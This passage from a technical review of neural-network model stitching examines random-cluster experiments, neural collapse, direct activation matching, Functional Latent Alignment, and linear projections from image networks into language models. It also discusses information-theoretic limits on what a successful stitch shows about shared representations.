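| Block 4 | 1,024 × 14×14 | 914 | 100% |
| Block 5 | 2,048 × 7×7 | 647 | 100% |
| Final classifier | 2,048 | 92 | 100% |

A second ResNet-50 with newer ImageNet weights and a baseline of 80.86% gave similar results. It reached 99.8% before block 3 and 100% at the later cuts, with only three to ten passes through the noise.

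Some of these scores are less informative than others. At the final classifier, a linear stitch can reproduce any linear classifier, so any receiver with enough features could score 100%. The cut labelled "block 5" is probably at the average pooling, because a ResNet-50 has only four groups of residual blocks and the results for the newer weights list average pooling after block 4. Averaging over positions is linear, so a linear stitch followed by the average and the classifier is still one linear classifier. If so, the birdsong hybrid's near miss at that cut also tests only the ImageNet sender, not the trained layers of the birdsong network.

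The strong evidence comes from the cuts before blocks 3 and 4, where nine and three residual units of the trained network remain, each with three convolutions. These layers are nonlinear, so the linear stitch cannot cancel them. They learned to process features of photographs, yet the stitch can make them classify 1,000 patterns of random numbers almost perfectly. Stitching in the middle of a large network can therefore give accuracy above the baseline even when the sender represents only the label.

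### What the failures at early cuts show

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the joins before blocks 1 and 2 did learn something, but their accuracy is far below the baseline. Poor cluster separation doesn't explain this, because the clusters are as far apart before block 1 as before block 4, where the stitched model makes no errors, and accuracy is lowest at the cut where they are furthest apart. Separable activations are therefore not enough for a successful join.

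These failures cannot be explained by the activations lacking information the receiver needs either, because each pattern determines its label. Almudévar and Ortega's condition therefore holds, and a perfect stitch exists if the stitch may be any function. The linear stitch falls short because, with 1,000 classes and 3,136 positions, a single 64×64 matrix has to translate more than three million unrelated patterns before block 1. Before block 4, a 1,024×1,024 matrix has to translate 196,000. The receiver's early blocks also detect local structure such as edges, and neighbouring positions in the noise are unrelated.

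Smith and colleagues suggest that slightly longer training might have been enough to join the earlier layers. That would change the score but not the interpretation of a failure at an early cut. If a sender that encodes the label perfectly can fail there, a real sender's failure does not show that its representation is missing something.

Smith and colleagues trained three VGG19 receivers on each dataset and stitched ten clusters into them at five cuts. Networks trained on digits beat their own baseline, and those trained on Correlated images kept their accuracy. Results for networks trained on colour varied widely, although every network received the same kind of noise. The worst case was at a cut just after the first convolution, where restarting the stitch several times gave accuracies from 40% to 80%. New clusters gave a similar range, and changing the learning rate made no difference.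 At that cut, the midpoint between clusters is more than 500 standard deviations away. A researcher who trained only one stitch could have found this pair nearly compatible or badly incompatible, depending on the random start.

Stitching is easier with fewer clusters. Smith and colleagues successfully stitched 10, 5 and 2 clusters into the ImageNet and Stylized networks, and with two clusters the ImageNet receiver reached 100% accuracy within one pass through the data. This is hardly surprising, because random guessing already scores 50% on two classes, and separating two clusters is much easier than the 1,000-class task behind the 76.13% baseline.

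### Trained networks also produce clusters

One could object that nobody compares a network with random numbers, so the experiment has little to do with how researchers use stitching. But the late layers of a trained classifier produce activations that look a good deal like these clusters. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets, including ImageNet, and continued long after the training error had practically vanished. They found four regularities in the last-layer activations of the training images, which they call neural collapse:

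- The activations of each class shrink towards their mean.
- The class means become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and equally far apart.
- The classifier's weights line up with the class means.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

For *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(*C* − 1), which corresponds to the widest angle that every pair of *C* vectors can share. Random centres come close to this arrangement once their overall mean is subtracted. The cosine between any two of them is then also about −1/(*C* − 1), and with 3,136 numbers per centre it typically deviates by about 0.02. The clustered noise therefore imitates a collapsed layer well.

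Collapse makes it easy to join networks trained on unrelated tasks. Suppose that both networks have collapsed completely and that the activations at the cut form a single vector. Let $z_k$ be the sender's mean for its class *k*, and let $u_{\pi(k)}$ be the receiver's mean for the output that the researcher has assigned to that class. The stitch only has to satisfy

$$S z_k + t = u_{\pi(k)} \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, C$$

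When the means are equally spaced, none of them is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights, so a solution *S*, *t* exists for every possible pairing of classes. The receiver then gets exactly the activations it would produce for its own classes, and it answers correctly. Only the number of classes has to match, so this works for a network trained on fish species and one trained on bird species as well as for two networks trained on the same photographs.

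How early in a network this happens varies. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the ratio of within-class to between-class variability decreases progressively through the layers. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023), within-class variability fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, so the deeper layers added little further clustering. In the networks trained on CIFAR-100, however, within-class variability did not decrease significantly over training.

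On ImageNet the clusters appear much later. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) examined a ResNet-152 and found two large groups at layer 142, one of animals and one of man-made things. At layer 148 these had split into many smaller groups, and only from layer 152 was there about one group per class. A real ImageNet sender therefore has clusters like the 1,000 artificial ones only at the end of the network. This is consistent with the birdsong experiment, where accuracy rose steeply at the last cuts.

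Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that the best possible solutions for certain deep ResNets and transformers, trained with a penalty on large weights, are approximately collapsed, and more so the deeper the network. Their experiments on images are consistent with this. However, the theorem describes only the optimum, and ordinary training may end far from it.

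Measurements suggest that it often does. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), within-class variance is about a ten-thousandth of between-class variance on MNIST but exceeds it on a reduced version of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual training length for a ResNet-50 on two image datasets or a language model on two text datasets. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, collapse on the training images did not carry over to test images. Stitched models are scored on test images. The digit networks in the stitching experiments trained for only four passes through the data, compared with 350 for the MNIST networks of Papyan and colleagues.

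Joins can work without complete neural collapse. Súkeník and colleagues measure collapse as total within-class variance divided by total between-class variance, which is zero for a fully collapsed layer. This ratio is about 0.13 for ten clusters of radius 0.1 and about 17 for a radius of 1.0, yet the stitched digit network still classified 96% of points from the widest clusters correctly. Random noise is a favourable case because it spreads evenly over thousands of directions, whereas real images of cats may vary in the direction of the dog cluster. Clustering, even without strict collapse, probably explains much of the success at late cuts.

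Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, had already proposed that clustering makes late layers easy to exchange. They tested this by stitching ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to one trained on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers that also has ten classes. For the same pairs of networks, the layers they could replace depended only on the stitch data. With data from the sender's task, they could replace the last few layers and keep the accuracy on that task. With data from the receiver's task, they could replace the early layers instead. General features can explain the early joins, and clusters that the stitch relabels can explain the late ones.

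They also found that these late activations can contain much more information than the class. Some of their networks were adversarially robust, meaning trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the input. They could reconstruct recognisable versions of individual CIFAR-10 images from the final activations of a hybrid with a robust sender and the last layers of an ordinary network. This would be impossible if all images of a class had the same activations.

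## Whether a stitch trained without labels still joins unrelated networks

The birdsong hybrid, the shifted digits and the random clusters all relied on task-loss training, which rewards any stitch that produces the right output. Direct matching instead trains the stitch to reproduce the activations that the receiver itself produces on the same input, which rules out some of the false successes. Its loss does not include the pairing π between classes and outputs. When a digit network is joined to itself, the best directly matched stitch leaves every activation unchanged, so the hybrid classifies a 7 as a 7 whatever the shifted labels require.

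At the last cut, a short calculation shows how far the two objectives differ. Let *z* and *u* be the sender's and receiver's activations for the same input, both shifted to have a mean of zero, and suppose that $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ has an inverse. Least squares then gives

$$S = \mathbb{E}[u z^\top]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[z z^\top]\big)^{-1}, \qquad W_B S z = \mathbb{E}\big[(W_B u) z^\top\big]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[z z^\top]\big)^{-1} z$$

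The right-hand expression is the best linear prediction, in squared error, of the receiver's scores $W_B u$ from the sender's activations. With task-loss training, the stitch could reproduce any linear classifier at this cut, and the receiver mattered only through the rank of $W_B$. With direct matching, the hybrid imitates the receiver's answers, including the wrong ones. The birdsong network of Smith and colleagues does worse than guessing on the photographs, so there is no reason to expect a directly matched hybrid to come close to the 88.4% that task-loss training reached.

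This calculation does not settle the harder cases, where the receiver answers correctly on the stitch data but for a different reason than the sender does.

### Balogh and Jelasity's case for direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity compared the two objectives with a test that any measure of similarity should pass. Within one network, each layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. Between two networks that differ only in their starting weights, each layer should be most similar to the layer in the same position. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10, stitched every layer to every other, and counted how often the most similar layer was the expected one. The last row of the table gives the rate expected from guessing among the ResNet's eight blocks or the transformer's twelve.

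| Measure of similarity | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Two networks, ResNet-18 | Two networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss training, accuracy of the hybrid | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy of the hybrid | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Centred kernel alignment | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
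| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Stitches trained on the task loss often failed even to match a layer with itself. Balogh and Jelasity started each stitch from the directly matched solution, which always passes that test, so training on labels must have caused the failure.

Some of these failures are less severe than the percentages suggest. In the ResNet-18, each layer stitched to itself kept 100% of the network's accuracy after rounding, but for every receiving layer at least one other sending layer also reached 100%, so the test picks a winner from near-ties. The more serious finding is that such distant layers tie at all. The output of the eighth block, fed back in after the first block, kept all of the accuracy, while the reverse join kept 40%. Almudévar and Ortega's result predicts this asymmetry, since the eighth block still holds the information about the label. Stitching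 measures what a layer can be used for, so it need not rank the corresponding layer first.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss training succeeds by producing activations the receiver never normally sees. For each layer, they trained a separate detector on the receiver's genuine activations. The detector assigns an energy score to each activation *u*,

$$E(u) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(u)}$$

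where the $f_k$ are its class scores, and they tuned it so that unfamiliar activations stand out. The results are expressed as the chance that the detector ranks a stitched activation as stranger than a genuine one. A value of 0.5 means that it cannot tell them apart, and 1 means that it always can.

The value was 1.00 for the stitch from the eighth block to the first, although accuracy was perfect. It was 0.55 when the first block was stitched to itself. It was 0.89 when the sixth block was stitched to itself, even though training began from a stitch that changed nothing. A few values were far below 0.5, such as 0.10 for the eighth block into the seventh, meaning the detector rated the stitched activations as more ordinary than the real ones. This is also a departure from the receiver's usual range.

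With direct matching, by contrast, the activations looked genuine where accuracy was high, and accuracy was low where they looked foreign. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that direct matching measures similarity better than task-loss training does. They still consider task-loss training suitable for showing that two networks are not similar, since a join that fails even with its help is hard to explain otherwise.

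They supported direct matching with two further tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers and ImageNet. In the first, they kept only the strongest directions in a layer's activations and checked whether the measure detected the degradation. In the second, they checked whether the measure ignored differences due only to starting weights. Both tests used the accuracy of a linear probe as the reference. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, was between 0.67 and 0.81 for direct matching in the first test and between 0.74 and 0.89 in the second. Direct matching was often the best of the measures compared and usually close to the best, although the comparison did not include task-loss training.

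These tests provide little evidence about networks trained on unrelated data, because both networks in each stitched pair had learned from the same dataset. The measure they use also doesn't distinguish which cues a network relies on. On the coloured digits, a probe would classify almost perfectly from either a colour-based or a shape-based network, so the tests would count the two as functionally the same.

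### What direct matching misses

Direct matching can reject a good join because it counts every error in the activations equally, whether or not the receiver's later layers respond to it. Suppose the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, as in most convolutional networks. An activation of −5 where the receiver would have had −1 adds 16 to the squared error but doesn't change the next layer's output. An activation of 0.2 instead of −0.2 adds only 0.16, but the next layer passes on a feature that should be absent. This may be why direct matching did so much worse than task-loss training in the join from ImageNet to celebrity faces.

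A stitch trained without labels can also join networks that rely on different features. Suppose the sender recognises coloured digits by colour, the receiver recognises them by shape, and the stitch is trained on images in which the two always agree. If both networks have collapsed completely, so that each maps all images of a class to the same activation, a linear stitch can map each of the sender's class means to the receiver's mean for the same class with zero matching error. Training uses no labels, but the receiver's activations already reveal the class, so the stitch can learn it from them.

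Real networks do not collapse completely, so by this argument, scores should be high at deep cuts and lower at earlier ones. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, by Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, reports results for the pixel-trained sender that fit this prediction. At deep cuts, direct matching and training on labels both rated the sender as similar to the ordinary CIFAR-10 receiver. At earlier cuts, direct matching gave low scores on the VGG-16 and the vision transformers.

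### Matching every layer after the cut

Functional Latent Alignment, which the same researchers proposed, is a compromise between the two objectives. The stitch has to reproduce the receiver's activations at the cut and also at every later layer up to the penultimate one:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_{l=\ell}^{L-1} c_l\, \frac{\big\lVert B_{\ell \to l}(s(A_{\le \ell}(x))) - B_{\le l}(x) \big\rVert}{\big\lVert B_{\le l}(x) \big\rVert}$$

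Here *L* is the receiver's final classifier, and $B_{\ell \to l}$ is the receiver's layers between the cut and layer *l* (none when *l* = ℓ). The weights $c_l$ sum to one and are normally equal. Dividing by the size of the receiver's activations keeps layers with large activations from dominating the sum. An error that doesn't affect later layers counts only at the cut, while an error that they amplify counts again at each layer it reaches. Mai and colleagues' final feature matching keeps only the last of these terms.

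The sum stops before the output so that the receiver's output is not used to train the stitch. If the activations matched perfectly at the penultimate layer, the outputs would match too, since only the fixed classifier remains. Leaving out the output matters when the match is imperfect, because many different activations give the same class scores. A term for the output would let the stitch produce any of them, which is how task-loss training arrives at activations the receiver never produces.

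In the ResNet-18 experiments, the sum covered nine places (the first convolution and the eight residual blocks). A cut after the first convolution gives nine terms, each with a weight of one ninth. A cut after the last block leaves one term, so the objective becomes direct matching apart from the division. The objective therefore adds almost no protection at the deepest cut, where networks that use different cues are easiest to join.

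Athanasiadis and colleagues scored hybrids by how closely their class probabilities *h* agree with the receiver's probabilities *g* on each image:

$$\frac{g^\top h}{\max(g^\top g,\; h^\top h)}$$

If the receiver gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the hybrid gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.58/0.82, or about 71%. This measure is stricter than accuracy, which would treat the two answers as identical. The pixel-trained sender still got high scores at deep cuts with Functional Latent Alignment.

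#### A shortcut that neither network learned

In the test with an ImageNet sender and coloured pixels absent from both networks' training data, ordinary training led the stitch to exploit the pixels under each of the four objectives, including the two that match activations.

A label-free stitch can learn a cue that the receiver doesn't use because direct matching is a regression. The receiver's activations for cats differ from those for ships, and the stitch has to predict that difference from the sender's activations. A sender trained on other classes may carry only weak information about the cat, while the coloured pixel identifies the class, so the best prediction relies on the pixel.

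An earlier version of the paper was more favourable to the new objective. Stitches trained on the task did well on images with the shortcut and worse on clean ones, while Functional Latent Alignment did about equally well on clean images whatever the shortcut, and better than direct matching. In another experiment, the stitch was trained on some of the classes and the hybrid was scored on all of them. This is a good test of whether a stitch translates between networks, because a real translation should also work for classes it was not fitted on. Functional Latent Alignment generalised best, most clearly when the two networks had learned different tasks. The revised paper does not overturn this ranking, but it shows that the best-ranked objective can still use shortcuts. The use of unseen pixels fell close to zero only with a further test that also accounts for input changes the sender ignores.

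#### Robustness that neither network has

Ordinary networks nearly always fail on adversarial images. Adversarial training, which includes such images in the training data, makes networks much more resistant. If a hybrid of two ordinary networks resists these images, the resistance must come from the stitch.

The earlier version of the paper trained the stitch on adversarial examples and compared the objectives on ResNets of 18 and 34 layers, trained on the same task or on different ones. Training on the task, with labels or with the receiver's output scores, could give high accuracy on adversarial images even when neither network was robust. Direct matching and Functional Latent Alignment gave more than zero robustness only when at least one of the networks was robust. This is the clearest success of label-free training, and it also holds when the networks were trained on different tasks.

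The revised paper measured agreement with the receiver for every combination of robust and ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10. With direct matching and Functional Latent Alignment, agreement changed smoothly with depth in every combination, on both clean and adversarial images. Robust and ordinary networks looked compatible by this measure, but the researchers reject that conclusion because of a further test. Learning from the receiver's output scores failed when the receiver was an ordinary network and the stitch data were adversarial.

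### Which mismatches each objective exposes

The table compares these results with the relabelling case. Its first row follows from the formulas, and the rest comes from Athanasiadis and colleagues' experiments with ordinary stitch training.

| Mismatch | Labels | Receiver's output scores | Direct matching | Functional Latent Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs paired arbitrarily with classes | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
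| Robustness that neither network has | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| Shortcut that neither network learned | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Different cues that agree on the stitch data | Hidden at deep cuts | Hidden at deep cuts | Hidden at deep cuts | Hidden at deep cuts |

Training the stitch to match the receiver's activations exposes a mismatch when the hybrid could succeed only by doing something the receiver cannot, such as naming fish with a birdsong classifier or resisting adversarial images. It does not expose a mismatch when the receiver already classifies the stitch data well, because the receiver's activations then contain the class, and the stitch can match them using any cue that predicts the class. The false success with coloured digits can therefore occur without labels, but the one with the birdsong classifier requires them.

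Direct matching also lowers scores without revealing anything specific about the networks. Among robust and ordinary networks, it generally gave the lowest agreement. Functional Latent Alignment gives less weight to errors that the receiving network ignores, so its low scores are somewhat easier to interpret.

### Autoencoders that draw digits from clothes

A class label is a very small output, and a stitch can hit it in many ways. The autoencoders of Smith and colleagues produce a whole image, which might seem harder to get right by accident. The stitch works on the 128 numbers that the encoder produces for each image. As well as pairing kinds of garment with digits, they tried a method that needs no classes at all. It encodes a batch of clothes *x* and a batch of digits *x′*, each with its own encoder, and finds the one-to-one pairing σ that brings the two sets of points closest together:

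$$\min_{s}\; \min_{\sigma}\; \sum_{i} \big\lVert s(A_{\le \ell}(x_i)) - B_{\le \ell}(x'_{\sigma(i)}) \big\rVert^2$$

The pairing is recomputed as the stitch improves. This resembles direct matching, except that the target for a coat image is the encoding of a nearby digit rather than the digit encoder's output for that same coat.

The hybrid drew clearer digits with this method than with paired classes, from both Fashion-MNIST clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs. The objective probably explains this, because it requires only that the stitched points, taken together, cover the region where the encodings of digits lie. A linear stitch can usually give them the same average and the same spread in every direction as the encodings of real digits, whatever the sender's points represent. The decoder, trained only to draw digits, then receives codes that resemble those of real digits and draws digits.

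The experiment shows that, with or without labels, a recognisable output is no evidence that the encoder and decoder share information. A stitch that ignored the encoder and sent the same typical code every time would also produce a digit. The experiment does not show that the coat determined the digit in any systematic way, since the free-pairing objective does not require two similar coats to become the same digit. Smith and colleagues judged the results by looking at example images. A digit classifier to check how consistently each garment becomes its assigned digit, and a control with an untrained encoder, would have made the result much more informative.

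In the earlier work they followed, Moschella and colleagues joined two autoencoders trained on the same digits from different starting weights, so a correct hybrid should return the digit it was given. This test doesn't work when the encoder was trained on clothes and the decoder on digits, because no output is correct for a given coat. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) also joined convolutional autoencoders and judged the images by eye, but it did not train the encoder or decoder any further, and it compared different ways of aligning the two spaces.

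### Captions that can be checked against the picture

A language model's output is rich and can be checked. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) joined image networks to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. A single linear layer turned each image into a series of vectors that took the place of words at the start of the language model's input. The language model then continued the phrase "A picture of". The researchers trained only the linear layer, on about three million captioned web images, and describe the method as a form of stitching.

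They compared senders with different amounts of exposure to language. BEIT learned by filling in hidden parts of images, an NF-ResNet-50 by naming ImageNet classes, and CLIP from full captions. The controls were an NF-ResNet-50 with random weights and, for questions about images, the language model with no image. The caption score, CIDEr-D, is higher when a caption shares informative words with captions written by people. An animal caption counts as correct if it names the animal shown, out of 50 kinds. The last column gives accuracy on questions about images after the model has seen four worked examples.

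| Sender | Caption score (COCO) | Right animal named | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | – | – | 37.0% |
| NF-ResNet-50, untrained | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50, trained | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |

The captions pass the control that the plain colour patches failed. They are almost useless when the sender is untrained, so the language model must be getting its description from what the image network learned. The question-answering scores are much weaker evidence. CLIP scores only 3.3 points above a language model given no image, and BEIT scores five points below it. Most of the score comes from guessing plausible answers, much as unbalanced attributes inflated the scores on celebrity faces.

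When a caption named the wrong animal, Merullo and colleagues measured how close that animal was to the correct one in WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary of English words, on a scale up to 1. The average was about 0.8 for all three trained senders, whereas random pairs of words in a related test scored about 0.4. BEIT seems to pass on that an animal is small and furry without distinguishing a squirrel from a rabbit. Linear probes confirmed that it encodes fine categories less well than the other two, so the stitch was not the only cause of its mistakes. Additional training on image labels raised BEIT's caption score from 22.3 to 51.0.

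Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and vision models learn "conceptually similar representation spaces". Their evidence supports this more strongly than class labels could, but does not fully establish it. The linear layer was trained on the task loss, with the captions as labels. If "cat" and "dog" had been swapped in all the training captions, the layer might well have learned to produce the wrong word, just as the digit network learned the shifted labels. For CLIP, the layer has 3,072 × 4,096 weights, or about 12.6 million, more than an entire ResNet-18. A stricter test would remove every training caption that mentions certain animals and check whether the hybrid can still name them. Merullo and colleagues also note that the language model can make a caption look better than it is. Once it has recognised a beach, it may add a sandcastle because sandcastles often accompany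 beaches in text.

Later researchers kept the networks frozen and the connections linear. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) trained linear layers in both directions, from images into the language model's space and from text into the image network's space. *Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (2024) added a second loss to the captioning loss, designed to make the projected images and the text carry the same information. This addresses a weakness of training on captions alone, which lets images be projected anywhere in the language model's space that produces the right words.

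*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) connected a frozen CLIP to the language model Gemma-2-2b-it with a linear layer. It then compared image and text representations using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few active features, many of them interpretable. Although the linear layer fed into the start of the language model, the images matched the model's own text features well only in its middle and late layers. A good caption therefore does not show that the projected image resembles words at the model's input. The language model's own layers appear to do part of the conversion from image to text features, much as the frozen layers of an image classifier can turn unfamiliar activations into the right class.

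*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) disputes that this delay occurs in every language model. It also trains the linear layer with an added loss, which penalises projected images that a sparse autoencoder trained on text cannot reconstruct. This restricts the stitch to activations that the receiver might plausibly produce, as matching the receiver's activations does in a classifier. A close fit after such training shows that a linear map can place images among the text features, but a projector trained only on captions gives better evidence of whether the two models arranged their features alike on their own.

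## Tests that ask whether two networks hold the same information

However researchers train the stitch, a good score shows only that the sender's activations are sufficient for whatever the score measures. Almudévar and Ortega work out what the activations are sufficient for, using a measure of information that depends on the model that has to use it. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, add a test of what each network ignores.

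### Information that a limited predictor can use

Standard information theory measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it sets no limit on the computing power of the user. By that measure, an intercepted encrypted message carries a great deal of information about an opponent's plans, although nobody without the key can extract it. With this example, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) motivates a measure that is relative to a set of allowed predictors $\mathcal{V}$, the predictive family. For activations *Z* and a label *Y*, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

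$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log f[z](y)\big]$$

Here $f[z](y)$ is the probability that the predictor *f* assigns to the correct label *y* given the activations *z*. The usable information $I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)$ is how much the activations lower this loss relative to the best predictor in the family that receives no input.

Suppose the activations are two random bits and the label is 1 when the bits differ. A small nonlinear network predicts the label perfectly, so the activations hold one bit of usable information for such networks. Measured by log loss, a linear classifier can do no better than giving each label a probability of one half, so the same activations hold no usable information for linear classifiers. A linear probe and a stitched model can therefore give different results for the same layer, and both results can be correct.

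### What the stitching loss measures

In stitching, the family contains the receiver's late layers applied to the receiver's own activations, and the same late layers applied to the sender's activations through any stitch the researcher allows. For this family, Almudévar and Ortega prove that

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_B\to Y\mid Z_A)=\max\Big(0,\;\inf_{s}\,\mathcal L\big(B_{>\ell}\circ s\circ A_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal L(B)\Big)$$

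where $\mathcal L$ is the average cross-entropy on the stitch data. The left side is the usable information about the label that the receiver's activations offer beyond the sender's. The right side is the stitching penalty, measured in loss instead of errors, with a negative penalty counted as zero.

Both losses depend on the labels and on the receiver's late layers, and the stitched loss also depends on the allowed stitches. A finding that two layers are similar therefore applies only to one task, one receiver and one kind of stitch. Allowing more kinds of stitch can only lower the best loss, so it can only make two networks look more alike. Almudévar and Ortega saw the same effect when they fitted one layer's activations directly to another's. For every pair of layers, the fit was closest with an arbitrary linear map, less close with a rotation and uniform scaling, and least close with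 a rotation alone. Centred kernel alignment closely tracked the fit with rotation and scaling (R² = 0.937, on fully connected networks only), so that score also depends on an implicit choice of which differences to ignore.

In this result, "information that the sender lacks" has a narrow meaning. The family contains no predictor that reads both sets of activations, so the formula compares how well each set does separately and does not measure what one would add to the other. For example, images might have two equally likely labels, with colour and shape each pointing to the right label 90% of the time and erring independently. A network that uses only colour and one that uses only shape would each be left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, out of one. A stitch that turns "colour indicates the first label" into "shape indicates the first label" would match the receiver's loss exactly,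 and so would the reverse stitch. But a predictor that used both cues would be left with only 0.26 bits, so each network holds 0.21 bits about the label that the other lacks.

This example also disproves one direction of Almudévar and Ortega's theorem for unrestricted stitches, under which a perfect stitch exists if and only if $I(Z_B;Y\mid Z_A)=0$. A perfect stitch does exist if the receiver's activations add no information about $Y$ to the sender's. The proof of the converse goes from "the sender leaves no more uncertainty about $Y$ than the receiver" to "the receiver adds nothing", but in the example the sender leaves no more uncertainty and the receiver still adds information. The converse does hold when the stitched model is always right and certain, because nothing then remains to be added. The coloured digits come close to that case, but an ImageNet classifier that gets a quarter of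 its photographs wrong does not.

### Stitching in both directions

Even with that correction, a single join is weak evidence, because it can succeed when the sender holds far more information than the receiver or when the receiver's baseline is low. Suppose one network distinguishes all ten digits and another only separates odd digits from even ones. With the ten digits as labels, the odd/even network is right at most 20% of the time. It fails badly as a sender into the digit network, but the reverse join passes easily because the odd/even network's own baseline is so low. A researcher who ran only the reverse join would call the two networks alike. The symmetric score avoids this by taking the worse of the two directions.

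Almudévar and Ortega measured how often the directions disagree, using 58 trained networks of 14 architectures on six image datasets. They compared only networks trained on the same dataset and of the same type, convolutional or fully connected, which gave 314 model pairings and 12,459 layer pairs. The counts match a design in which every two such networks are compared in both orders and every network is also compared with itself, so nearly a quarter of the comparisons are between layers of the same network. The difference between the two directions was usually close to zero, which the researchers attribute to neighbouring layers with almost identical activations, but the distribution had long tails.

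The asymmetry also suggests that the late-to-early joins that puzzled Hernandez and colleagues could work even if the late layers kept only the label. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which was that some networks might keep most of the fine detail of an image through every layer.

Two-way stitching takes little extra training because it only doubles the number of small connectors. That number grows quickly in a full comparison, though. Comparing a 10-layer network with a 13-layer one takes 130 stitches in each direction. The test detects when a network has lost information about the label, but not when two networks keep that information through different cues, as the coloured digits showed.

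### Fine and coarse tasks

If the task changes to predicting only "odd" or "even", the odd/even network and the other network can both supply the label perfectly, so they count as functionally similar. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two networks are functionally similar for a label *Y*, in the strict sense that neither adds anything to the other, they are also functionally similar for any coarser label $Y'=g(Y)$. Both networks assign the same probabilities to the fine labels, so the sums of those probabilities within each coarse class are also the same. The reverse doesn't hold, because different fine-label probabilities can have the same sums. The finest task is to reconstruct the input itself. Functional similarity for that task is informational similarity (Almudévar and Ortega call it representational similarity), and it guarantees functional similarity for every label that the input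 determines.

The researchers tested the rule on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They took networks trained on the 100 classes, froze the layers, and trained a new linear classifier for the 20 groups. The similarity score for the coarse task was at least as high as the score for the fine one, apart from rare exceptions near the top of the scale, which they attributed to training noise. This result goes somewhat beyond the theorem, which covers only perfect similarity. None of the networks had been trained only on the coarse task, so the experiment shows how the similarity score depends on the labels used to measure it, but not how training on different labels would change the network.

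In another experiment, they compared functional similarity with how well each layer's activations predict the other's:

$$S(Z_A\to Z_B)=1-\frac{\inf_{\psi}\,\mathbb E\lVert Z_B-\psi(Z_A)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Z_B)}$$

This is the share of the variance in $Z_B$ that the best allowed map ψ can explain, and they again took the lower value of the two directions. They counted a stitch as successful when it kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. Nearly every stitch succeeded as the share approached 1, but many also succeeded when it was low, for all three kinds of map. So even among networks trained on the same images, a successful stitch is poor evidence that the activations match.

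The usual stitch data worsen the problem for networks trained on unrelated tasks because they have so few classes. Ten equally common classes amount to only 3.3 bits per input. Two networks that both classify perfectly need to share only that much information about each image, and everything else in their activations may differ. With a thousand classes, they need to share about ten bits, which is still very little for a photograph.

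A finer task can still fail to show that two networks hold different information. With coloured digits, for example, one could vary the background colour at random and ask for both the colour and the digit, which gives 100 labels. A network whose activations contain only the colour can be right at most 10% of the time, and so can one whose activations contain only the digit, so a score that divides one accuracy by the other could be near 1. Only a predictor that reads both sets of activations would reveal the difference, since it could reach 100%. Training this joint predictor takes little compute and gives an estimate of what each network adds, but it requires images in which colour and digit do not always agree, so it cannot be done with the original data alone.

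### Networks without a common input

All of these definitions assume that the sender and receiver process the same input. The formula averages both losses over the same labeled images, and "what the receiver adds" means what it adds about those images.

The birdsong classifier does not fit this scheme. Feeding it the photographs gives the two networks a common input, but it does worse than guessing on them. A stitch that ignored the sender could match that, so the formula would return zero missing information for almost any sender. If the baseline is instead the classifier's accuracy on bird recordings, as it is for Smith and colleagues, the two losses come from different inputs with different labels, and their difference does not measure information about either set of labels. With random clusters there is no image, only a pattern generated from the label. In these cases the claim that the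 sender lacks nothing the receiver has is undefined rather than false.

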